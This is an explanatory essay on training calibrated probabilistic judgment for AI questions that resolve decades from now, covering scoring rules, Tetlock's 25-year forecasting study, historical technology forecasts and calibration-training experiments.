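# Training calibrated judgment about AI outcomes that will not be known for decades

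## What calibration is and why it needs answers

Judgmental forecasting means putting probabilities on future events by informed judgment rather than by formula alone. A forecaster is calibrated when events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. People mostly learn calibration by making forecasts and then seeing the answers. Many questions about advanced artificial intelligence may have no answer for decades. One example, from Tereick's talk *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts* at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, is whether an AI will have superhuman abilities on a wide range of cognitive tasks fifty years from now.

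Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to an outcome fifty years away. To learn from that forecast, they have to wait the fifty years, and they need a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. Applying that rule is called "resolving" the question. They also need a written record of the number and their reasons, since they will forget both. And they need many other resolved questions of the same kind, because one outcome is very little evidence about a forecast that is consistent with either result.

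*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) uses numbers to show why calibration has to be judged over many forecasts. If someone gives a statement a 0.7 chance of being true and it turns out false, that does not discredit the 0.7. But if someone gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong. Forecasts about 2070 can't be checked this way yet because their outcomes aren't known.

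### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is overconfident if their 80% forecasts come true 70% of the time, and underconfident if they come true 95% of the time. In the evidence that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, people were overconfident in most tasks, and most overconfident when they had to give ranges. People asked for ranges that would miss the true value only 2% of the time gave ranges that missed it 20 to 50% of the time. Forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone often take this form, giving a range of years.

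Good forecasting requires both calibration and discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, reflects both. For a single forecast, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all their questions, and lower scores are better.

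Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the standard way of splitting that average, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the base rate (the share of the events that happened) multiplied by one minus the base rate. It is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. Miscalibration and discrimination both use groups of forecasts with the same stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, weighted by group size. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate, weighted the same way.

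In an invented example, a forecaster answers ten yes-or-no questions. The forecaster gives a probability of 80% to five of the events, and three of them happen. The forecaster gives 20% to the other five, and one happens. Four of the ten events happen, so the base rate is 0.4.

- Uncertainty: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.
- Miscalibration: the 80% group came true 60% of the time and the 20% group exactly 20% of the time, so half of 0.2² plus half of zero, which is 0.02.
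- Discrimination: the two groups' shares, 0.6 and 0.2, each lie 0.2 from the base rate, so 0.2² = 0.04.
- Brier score: 0.24 + 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.22.

Adding up the ten squared gaps directly gives 2.2, or 0.22 per question, as it should. The table compares this forecaster with two others on the same ten questions.

| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
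| 80% on five, 20% on five | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 60% on the same first five, 20% on the others | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 40% on all ten | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

The forecaster in the bottom row states the base rate every time. Their calibration is perfect, since 40% of their 40% forecasts came true, and they have told nobody which events to expect. The overconfident forecaster in the top row still beats them. So a training programme that measured calibration alone could reward people for saying nothing useful. (There is also a catch in the bottom row: the base rate in Murphy's formula is that of the resolved questions, which nobody knows until they resolve. Before then a forecaster has to borrow one from comparable past cases.)

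The split needs care when the questions are about different things, as lists of AI questions usually are. "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the bill fail?" are the same question, but turning one into the other changes the base rate. Suppose we reversed the wording of one question where the forecaster in the top row said 20% and the answer was no, so that the forecast became 80% and the answer became yes. The Brier score would still be 0.22, but measured miscalibration would drop from 0.02 to about 0.012. Merkle and Hartman deal with this by averaging the split over the different ways of choosing which answer counts as "yes". Ten forecasts are also far too few to detect real miscalibration. If one more of the events in the 80% group had happened, the forecaster would have looked perfectly calibrated.

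### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability r that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Written as a penalty, it is −ln(r). Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Under the Brier score, someone who believes an event has probability p but states q expects a penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

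The two scores differ most when an event happens that a forecaster considered almost impossible. Suppose one person gave the event a probability of 1% and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, 0.980 and 0.998, because the squared gap can never exceed 1. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9, which are further apart because the difference between them depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, here ten to one. Every further tenfold cut in the probability adds another 2.3, and a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty.

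The logarithmic score is the more sensible of the two for questions about AI catastrophe, where the dispute may be over whether a risk is 1% or 0.1%. But one surprising event can outweigh the rest of a forecaster's record, and the fewer answers there are, the more the score depends on that event.

### What an answer supplies

An answer has three uses in Tereick's account. It lets an organiser pay forecasters by their accuracy, which gives them a reason to look things up and think hard. It shows which forecasters are good. And it gives forecasters something to learn from. A forecasting tournament run for US intelligence from 2010 had all three benefits because most of its hundreds of questions about elections, wars and markets closed within weeks or months. Its organisers could therefore identify the "superforecasters", the people with the best records. None of this is possible with a question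 about 2070, and a substitute that serves one use need not serve the others. For example, paying people for agreeing with a respected panel might motivate them to work hard without teaching them anything about AI.

Experiments have directly tested whether people learn calibration from feedback. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, with feedback before each of the last three. Showing people their own calibration improved it. *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* reports experiments that gave people the outcomes for a time and then stopped. The improvement lasted after the feedback ended, so the forecasters had learned from the outcomes and had not merely been more careful while receiving them. More feedback did not help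 further, apparently because people had already learned the direction of their bias. But the feedback also made their forecasts noisier, and in one experiment the extra noise cancelled the gain in accuracy.

Forecasters may need only a modest number of answers to correct a general tendency towards overconfidence. It is much harder to learn discrimination, the ability to tell which of two AI developments is likelier.

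### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, from "wicked" ones, where it is poor, misleading or missing. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century New York physician known for spotting typhoid before symptoms appeared. The physician felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid, and he was always right because he was spreading the disease with his hands.

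Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the idea more precise. They compare the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which the person applies the lesson. The environment is kind if the two match apart from random error, and wicked if they differ systematically, in which case seeing more cases might not help. One of their wicked cases is prediction beyond the range of past data, which describes most forecasting about AI more capable than any yet built. Another is prediction that changes its own outcome. With AI, this could work the opposite way from the typhoid story. If a warning leads to precautions that prevent the harm, the person who gave it looks like a bad forecaster.

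In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman, a sceptic of expert intuition, and Klein, an admirer of it, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the person must have had a chance to learn them through long practice with fast, clear feedback. Both conditions hold for experienced nurses who sense an infection in a newborn before the blood test shows it. The first does not hold for people who pick individual stocks, however long they practise.

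Kahneman and Klein's paper is about intuition, the judgment that comes to mind without deliberate effort. Someone forecasting AI can also calculate, build a model or look up a base rate, so the conditions don't prove that calibrated forecasts of distant events are impossible. They do explain why feeling sure is no evidence of skill. The paper also describes a problem that applies directly to AI experts. Professionals get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, which gives them justified confidence in those judgments. They then feel the same confidence in their long-term judgments, where the feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". For example, an engineer who is usually right about what next quarter's model will do may feel just as sure about the 2050s.

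### The weather forecasters

Weather forecasters are the standard example of people who learned calibration on the job. According to *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, the US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, and meteorology has since built up sets of evaluated forecasts unmatched in any other field. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain for tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, then repeats the exercise. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found that samples of the service's forecasts were fairly well calibrated but somewhat weak in discrimination, so even these forecasters had not developed both abilities equally.

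Fast answers do not guarantee calibration either. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 169,163 forecasts for 42 American locations, made between zero and nine days ahead. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The software was probably the cause. Instead of setting the percentage themselves, the channel's forecasters changed the verbal description, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the number, apparently treating all chances below 30% as more or less alike. Outcomes arrived every day, but they tested a number that no person had chosen. A training programme should therefore have people state probabilities themselves and show them how those same probabilities scored.

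The study also measured skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on the Brier score of someone who always states the base rate. Skill was 36% for same-day forecasts, 8% at five days and close to zero at seven, although people rarely adjusted the computer's forecasts beyond the sixth day. The overconfident forecaster with the ten invented questions also has a skill of 8%. Even with daily answers and good physics, forecasts made a week ahead had almost no advantage over the base rate.

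### Why AI questions teach slowly

Compared with rain, the question about superhuman AI in fifty years has three separate faults as teaching material.

A forecaster who answers a fifty-year question about AI at thirty will be eighty when the result comes in, too late for a payment to motivate them or a correction to help.

There are also few questions like it. A forecaster who predicts rain gets hundreds of answers a year, while the large questions about AI might number a few dozen, and many of those are correlated. If progress turns out much faster than expected, forecasts about automated research, job losses and military use could all be wrong for the same reason. We may learn little more about a forecaster from even a hundred such questions than from five independent ones.

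Somebody decades from now will also have to interpret the forecast's wording, deciding which tasks count as a "broad range" and whether "superhuman" means better than a typical person or better than the best one. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues noted in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) that no measure existed of progress towards targets as broad as human-level machine intelligence. The experts they surveyed considered checking forecasts that are still partly unresolved to be among the field's most important problems. Forecasting is easier with a measure that keeps its meaning over time, as chess ratings did. A 1995 textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the human champion in 1997. Few AI tests stay in use that long, because developers tend to drop a test once their systems do well on it.

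Fixing one fault in a question may not fix the others. Moving the deadline from 2070 to 2030 shortens the wait for an answer but doesn't clarify a vague definition, and a precisely worded question about 2070 still can't be resolved until then.

However, calling a question distant is itself a forecast. Informed people expect very capable AI anywhere from the next few years to the second half of the century, so some questions classed as distant may resolve soon, and it is worth settling their wording and recording forecasts on them now. A question that asks whether something will happen by 2070 can resolve "yes" in any year, but "no" only in 2070, so the early answers will all be "yes". Anyone who learns from these answers will see only events that happened and miss those that never do, which is a wicked environment in Hogarth's sense.

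## Finding out which distant questions allow any skill

Some distant questions may be beyond anyone's skill, and practice would be wasted on them. The designers of a training programme should therefore start by choosing a target question, the distant question they want trainees to judge well, and checking whether anyone has done well on similar questions. Few records go back far enough to help. The most useful one comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected 25-year forecasts about world politics in 1988 and 1997 and could score them all by 2022.

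### Nuclear weapons and borders

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 possible nuclear powers, mostly countries, would declare itself a nuclear power, with a verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders, such as whether part of Sudan would break away. Four of the 1988 forecasters and eleven of the 1997 forecasters counted as experts on nuclear proliferation because they had worked or published on it. Nine counted as experts on borders and secession. The rest were highly educated generalists.

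The researchers wanted to give forecasters a fair chance, so they looked for topics where change is slow, happens in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, and has causes that scholars partly understand. They left out countries like Iceland that nobody expected to build nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions resolved as "yes".

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The second column is the score of someone who always forecasts the base rate for that topic and horizon.

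| Topic and horizon | Always the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across all three horizons, proliferation experts averaged 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. On borders, experts averaged 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. So 25-year forecasts can beat the base rate, and expertise helped on proliferation but not on borders.

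The proliferation experts outscored the non-experts mainly on discrimination, which measures how well forecasts separate the countries that went nuclear from those that didn't. The experts scored 0.046 and the non-experts 0.023. At 25 years, the experts had given an average of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while the non-experts had given 52% and 13%. When the experts gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for non-experts. Miscalibration was similar across groups, at 0.002 for the proliferation experts, 0.003 for the non-experts and 0.002 for both groups on borders. These scores correspond to a typical gap of about five percentage points between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

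Forecasters needed little knowledge to be well calibrated on these questions, because "zero" was usually the right answer. Training that only removed overconfidence would have done little to give generalists expertise in proliferation.

Error also grew with the horizon, by about 0.002 a year on nuclear questions and 0.005 on borders, which gives the paper's figure of 2.5 times faster growth on borders. Both numbers are rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7. Some growth was inevitable, because more events happen in 25 years than in five and the questions become less one-sided, so comparing forecasters with the base rate is fairer. On borders, going by the rounded scores in the table, their Brier score was a third lower (better) than the base rate's at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25. The proliferation experts' score was still half the base rate's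 at 25 years.

### How much weight the results can bear

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They asked the long-range questions as a sideline to a larger project and told forecasters to answer quickly. Forecasters gave probabilities in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers, and a zero could mean that the forecaster thought an event had a 4% chance or a 0.01% chance.

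The number of events may matter more than the number of forecasters, though it is a less obvious problem. Only three countries changed nuclear status: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan tested in response to India, so these are closer to two independent events than three. The significance tests treat 126 combinations of country, year of forecast and horizon as separate observations, although a 5-year and a 25-year forecast about Pakistan share much of the same history. The tests therefore make the experts' advantage look more certain than it is.

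The base rate is also an odd benchmark. It benefits unfairly from hindsight, but it gives Sweden the same chance of getting a nuclear bomb as Pakistan, when an ordinary newspaper reader would have rated Pakistan's chance higher. Comparing experts with generalists is more informative.

A nuclear attack before 2007 would have reversed part of the result. In 1997 the forecasters also gave probabilities for the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts put the ten-year risk at 5% on average and non-experts at 13%, and since no such attack occurred, the experts scored better. If one had, the experts would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against the non-experts' 0.73. Because we see only one run of history, scores on an event that has hardly ever happened favor whoever gave the lowest probability, until it happens. The two groups also gave similar estimates of the longer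 risks, at 29% and 30% for 50 years and 40% and 42% for 100, so knowing who had the better record would barely have changed the forecast for 2097.

Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, and the gain was largest at 25 years, probably because much of the disagreement at that distance was random error that averaging removes.

### Radical Skepticism and Moderate Meliorism

Tetlock and colleagues set up the study as a contest between two schools of thought. They describe both in idealised form, which means few people hold either view exactly.

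Radical Skeptics think that long-range forecasting is futile. Complex societies react to tiny disturbances, and our measurements are too crude to detect the ones that matter. Once a disturbance has pushed events off course, we can't know whether other forces will pull them back or push them further away. Skeptics therefore think luck best explains any apparent skill at long range. Even the 25-year study partly fits this view. The researchers picked slow-moving topics in a calm period, yet expertise still didn't improve forecasts about borders. A skeptic can say that the proliferation experts simply followed the news, and that their assumptions happened to suit the quarter-century that followed.

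Moderate Meliorists think that long-range forecasting often fails but doesn't have to. They believe many complex systems are less sensitive than skeptics suppose, and some tend to return to a stable state, which creates pockets of predictability. How long a pocket lasts depends on outside shocks, which are often partly foreseeable themselves. They compare forecasters to structural engineers, who can't predict the year a house will slide down a hill but can estimate how the risk depends on the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations. Building a nuclear bomb has similar physical requirements, set by engineering, whereas political science has no comparably firm account of what makes borders move. That could explain why expertise helped only with forecasts about nuclear weapons.

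Skeptics also object that most of the nuclear questions were easy, and meliorists have a partial answer. The experts kept their lead when the researchers counted only the three countries that went nuclear as hard cases. This is a weak check, because anyone who gives high probabilities does well on a list of things that happened. But the experts also kept their lead when the list included Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. None of those countries tested a weapon, so a forecaster who gave high probabilities to every country would have scored worse on those four.

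The sweeping version of skepticism now has a small counterexample. Meliorists, however, have trouble picking the predictable topics in advance. The researchers chose nuclear status and borders by the same rules, and learned only from the results that experts had an advantage on one of them. The paper proposes that the two schools settle such disputes by staking their reputations on numbers agreed beforehand.

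### Forecasts of technology

AI is a technology as well as a political matter, so old technology forecasts are in some respects a closer comparison. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. About 45% came true, according to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. If Kahn and Wiener meant that 90 to 95% would come true, they were severely overconfident. But Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) found that about 80% of their forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

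Two larger studies seem to contradict each other about long horizons. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found that only the forecasting method and the horizon had a significant effect. The success rate was 38 to 39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), ten senior US Army scientists graded 81 forecasts about the year 2020 on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecasts came from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and received an average grade of 0.76.

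Much of the gap comes from how the studies defined success. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen close to the predicted year, within 30% of the horizon either way. Kott and Perconti asked whether a working system existed by 2020 in any technologically developed country. If someone in 1991 predicted a device for 2020 and it appeared in 2001, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as fully correct. Under the 30% rule it would be a failure, because the window opens in 2011. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so there is no simple way to correct the dates.

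The 0.76 is also flattering for other reasons. Kott and Perconti removed caveats from the original forecasts, so "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". They had no baseline for judging how hard the forecasts were. They also did not count technologies that appeared but that no one on their list had predicted, which they call perhaps the more profound limitation. Under this scoring, a forecaster who predicts ten minor inventions but misses the one that changes warfare gets a perfect grade. For AI, such an omission could matter more than all the correct forecasts combined.

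Even so, forecasts about computing and related technologies have repeatedly been more accurate than others. Kott and Perconti's forecasts about information (sensing, computing, cyber operations and command systems) averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues found the same for computer and robotics forecasts, but couldn't explain it from their data. Albright suggested that computing had steady trends in capability and cost, already visible in 1967, that forecasters could extend. If so, forecasts about computing needn't be as accurate where there is no such trend. We can use a steady fall in the price of computing to predict which machines will be affordable, but it is much less help in predicting what people will manage to do with them.

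### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

The grantmaking researcher Luke Muehlhauser looked for a better record than these studies provide and mostly failed to find one. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives seven reasons for this, most of which are mistakes that people recording AI forecasts today could avoid.

Many forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" can't be checked, because nobody knows whether a program that only plays chess would qualify. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is specific enough to check, but even precise forecasts are sometimes hard to score. One 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources available for checking it disagreed, and one of them counted only people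 aged 15 and over.

Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration. There is usually no baseline, such as a simple extension of the trend or a poll of educated people made at the same time, so a list of easy predictions can look impressive. The forecasters also had little reason to be accurate, since hardly anyone planned to check their predictions.

Muehlhauser's last two reasons limit what we could conclude even from a good record. The studies are not experiments, so one method may beat another because different people used it on different questions. It is also hard to know whether results about elections or defence budgets apply to the decisions someone faces now.

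To get better evidence, Muehlhauser commissioned a new study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). Mullins extracted 761 usable forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, but could establish what had happened for only 435 of them. Trend analysis was more accurate than expert opinion, economic forecasts did worst, and forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those for ten. This last result seems to conflict with the drop in accuracy that Fye and colleagues found. But Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen, and so judged some forecasts strangely. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

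### What forecasting websites show about horizon

Public forecasting websites avoid several of these faults because they record the probabilities their users state. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* analysed forecasts with horizons from a day to ten years, about 45,000 each from Metaculus and PredictionBook, two sites used mostly by hobbyists. Across all forecasts, the correlation between horizon and Brier score was practically zero (0.02 on one site and −0.02 on the other). On average, questions with longer horizons received slightly more accurate forecasts.

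When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, those made closer to its resolution were generally more accurate. Comparisons across different questions can hide this effect because people ask different things about next week and about 2030. If far-off questions more often concern unlikely events, they are easier to score well on. Someone who always says 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09 when 10% of the events happen, while someone who always says 50% gets a worse score of 0.25 when half of them do, though neither knows anything beyond the base rate. The data also leave out every question that is still open.

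The estimated horizon at which PredictionBook forecasts become no better than chance was 18 years with one type of curve and 75 days with another, which shows how little can be concluded from these data.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that users of both sites overestimated the chance that a question would resolve "yes", and that the error seemed to grow with the horizon. This may partly reflect how people write questions, since a "yes" usually means that something new has happened. On questions about borders, by contrast, the probabilities given by Tetlock's forecasters were about three percentage points too low at 25 years. A trainee should therefore compare forecasts with a base rate for the particular topic, without assuming that all long-range probabilities need lowering.

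Skill at a given horizon also depends on who is forecasting. The footnotes to Muehlhauser's review on the Open Philanthropy site describe a chart from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the US intelligence tournament. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly at chance in putting their forecasts on the correct side of 50%. Superforecasters were well above chance, and about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser considers this compatible with a slow decline in accuracy at longer horizons, though the chart does not extend much beyond a year. Metaculus found that its AI forecasts robustly beat naive baselines, but that result also comes only from questions that had already resolved.

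### Sorting AI questions

These records suggest three checks to run on a target question before anyone trains for it. These checks are a starting point, since nobody has tested them on AI questions with known answers.

The first check is whether the thing being forecast changes slowly, or at least at a steady rate. A country's nuclear status changes slowly. The price of computing has changed fast, but its trend was steady enough for forecasters in 1967 to use. A question that depends on one sudden decision or accident fails this check.

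The next thing to check is whether the event's drivers are known. Before giving a number, the forecaster should be able to write down a few facts that would make the event more or less likely. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that four questions might reproduce much of what the proliferation experts did: whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its existence, whether alliances could reassure it, and whether pressure or help could make it stop. If two informed people disagree about whether a fact makes the event more or less likely, the drivers are not known.

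The final step is to look for a usable base rate by listing comparable past cases and counting how many changed over a period as long as the horizon. The 5% to 25% band from the 25-year study is a reasonable guide for yes-or-no questions. If the rate is well below that band, anyone who answers "no" to everything will look skilled. Two people should count separately, and if one gets 3% and the other 40%, they don't have a usable base rate yet.

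The table applies the checks to four invented questions about 2050. The entries are judgments, and an informed reader might change some of them.

| Question | Slow or steady? | Known drivers? | Usable base rate? | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a named country train its own leading AI models? | Probably slow | Money, chips, electricity, skilled people | Perhaps, from the spread of other costly technologies | Worth training on |
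| How much computing power will the largest AI system use? | Fast, possibly steady | Chip prices, budgets, electricity | Past growth rates | Extend the trend, and allow for a break in it |
| Will a named government ban the largest systems? | Sudden | Partly | Weak, from bans on other technologies | Stay near the base rate |
| Will AI cause a disaster that kills a million people? | Sudden | Disputed | None | Record the forecasts, but don't rank people by them yet |

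Passing all three checks doesn't guarantee that expertise will help. The border questions would have passed, and people who had published on borders forecast them no better than people who hadn't. A programme can find out early whether expertise helps by giving specialists and generalists the same short-range questions on the topic. In the 25-year study, which allows a comparison of only two topics, accuracy fell faster on the one where experts had no lead at the start. If AI specialists can't beat well-read generalists on questions about the next two years, there is little reason to pay extra for their opinion about 2050.

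## Training on quick questions and what carries over to other subjects

Once a programme has chosen its target questions, it can start training people on quite different ones. Organisers usually choose general-knowledge questions because they have the answers and trainees mostly don't. A trainee can make a hundred judgments in an afternoon and see all of them scored. AI forecasters don't need to know facts such as the populations of cities, so this training is only worthwhile if some of what trainees learn carries over to other subjects.

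### A calibration exercise, step by step

Douglas Hubbard, the author of *How to Measure Anything*, runs a company that sells one of the best-known courses of this kind. It is online and takes three to four hours. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, describe the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. The trainee judges 20 statements true or false (one says that Mars is farther from Earth than Venus is) and gives a confidence between 50% and 100% for each. They also answer 20 numerical questions, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, with a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the answer.
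2. They test each range against a bet. Would they rather win a prize if the range contains the answer, or win the same prize on a spin of a wheel that pays out 90% of the time? If they prefer the wheel, the range is too narrow. People who start with narrow ranges rarely widen them enough, so the course tells them to start absurdly wide and narrow down.
3. They assume that their answer is wrong and think of a plausible reason why.
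4. They see their scores at once. About 18 of the 20 ranges should contain the answer. For the statements, they add up their confidences: someone who was 75% confident on average should have 15 right.
5. They adjust and repeat the exercise with new questions.

The course contains six such tests. Under its rule for true-or-false questions, trainees are not yet calibrated if their number of correct answers is more than two away from the expected number. That is harsh for a test of 20 statements, because someone who is perfectly calibrated and 75% confident in every answer would fail about one time in five by chance. It is better to pool several tests before telling anyone that they are poorly calibrated. The course's rule for ranges is safer, because a score below 14 counts as a sign of overconfidence and a calibrated person would almost never score that low.

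The same exercise works with events that resolve within weeks, such as whether a company will release a promised AI model this month. The answers come more slowly, but trainees can practise looking things up, which trivia questions don't allow.

People seem to need little training on quick questions to improve their calibration. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result. About a third of the participants were already using probabilities well on some tasks before the training.

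The feedback may matter more than the number of sessions. In the 11-session experiment, an experimenter spent five to ten minutes talking each person through their results. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested a format meant to work at scale without a skilled instructor. It did not improve calibration in either experiment, one with 610 people and the other with 871. A programme that plans to email people their scores should check that this changes what they do.

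### Laboratory tests of transfer

Transfer means improvement on one kind of question after training on another. Adams and Adams tested it in a 1961 experiment, described in a review by Lichtenstein and colleagues. People estimated the percentage of blue dots in arrays of blue and red ones on the first day, judged general statements true or false on the second and fourth, and lifted weights blindfolded on the third. On the fifth day they got a new task, deciding whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. Eight people who had received calibration feedback on the earlier days were significantly better calibrated on the word task than eight who hadn't. The review doesn't give the size of the difference. When Adams and Adams trained 14 people directly on the word task in 1958, the group's average calibration error fell by 48% over five sessions, while that of six people without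 calibration feedback rose by 36%.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had less success. Their training produced modest gains on several related tasks and none at all on two others.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, retested 15 of the people they had trained, three to twelve months afterwards, on 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates. They compared this group with 12 untrained people and eight specialists, mostly researchers who had studied calibration in others. Miscalibration, the same squared measure as in Murphy's formula, was 0.0055 for the trained group, 0.0118 for the untrained group and 0.0100 for the specialists. All eight specialists were underconfident because they knew that people tend to be overconfident and had overcorrected. The trained group had also become more careful about claiming certainty.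 They said 100% for about a tenth of their answers and were right on 96% of those, while the untrained group said 100% for more than a fifth and were right on 85%.

The trained group may have been lucky, because the test was about as hard for them as the last round of their training. They got 68% of the questions right on the test and 67% in that round. Confidence should have risen as much as accuracy from the hard half of the test to the easy half, but it rose only 30% as much in the trained group, compared with 37% in the untrained group and 60% among the specialists. The trained group may therefore have learned a level of confidence that suited questions of one difficulty, and kept it when the difficulty changed. If so, someone trained on questions about next month could bring the same confidence to questions about 2050, where it would be much too high.

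Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested whether calibration training on general knowledge carries over to a professional subject. They asked 54 students and recent graduates in petroleum engineering for ranges that should contain the answer 80% of the time. Before training, the ranges of the group due to be trained contained the answer 42% of the time. After training, this rose to 59% on new general-knowledge questions but only to 50% on petroleum engineering questions, still well below 80%. The untrained group did equally well on the engineering questions, so the improvement there can't be clearly attributed to the training. However, more of the untrained group had previously taken a course that covered calibration (72% against 40%), which may have hidden some transfer.

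Another encouraging result comes from real forecasts. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. The researchers called the study exploratory and relied on statistical matching to make their groups comparable.

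### Why calibration training doesn't teach the subject

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared two kinds of training for judging the age of artworks. They showed 84 undergraduates slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. One group then saw a graph of their own calibration and discussed it with an experimenter for a few minutes. A second group heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a third got no training. Everyone then judged 100 new slides.

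The table gives the results for the hard slides. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage correct, in percentage points. Discrimination is the same quantity as in Murphy's formula, so higher is better.

| Training | Overconfidence, before → after | Discrimination, before → after | Brier score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on own calibration | 19 → 11 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
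| Art history lecture | 18 → 18 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.29 → 0.23 |
| None | 19 → 17 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.29 → 0.27 |

Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve people's ability to tell a Renaissance painting from a medieval one (the small drop could be chance). The lecture improved that ability but did not reduce overconfidence. On the easy slides, it raised overconfidence from 4 to 11 points, because people had learned something and assumed they had learned more. A course on how AI works could likewise make forecasters more overconfident if they don't also get calibration feedback.

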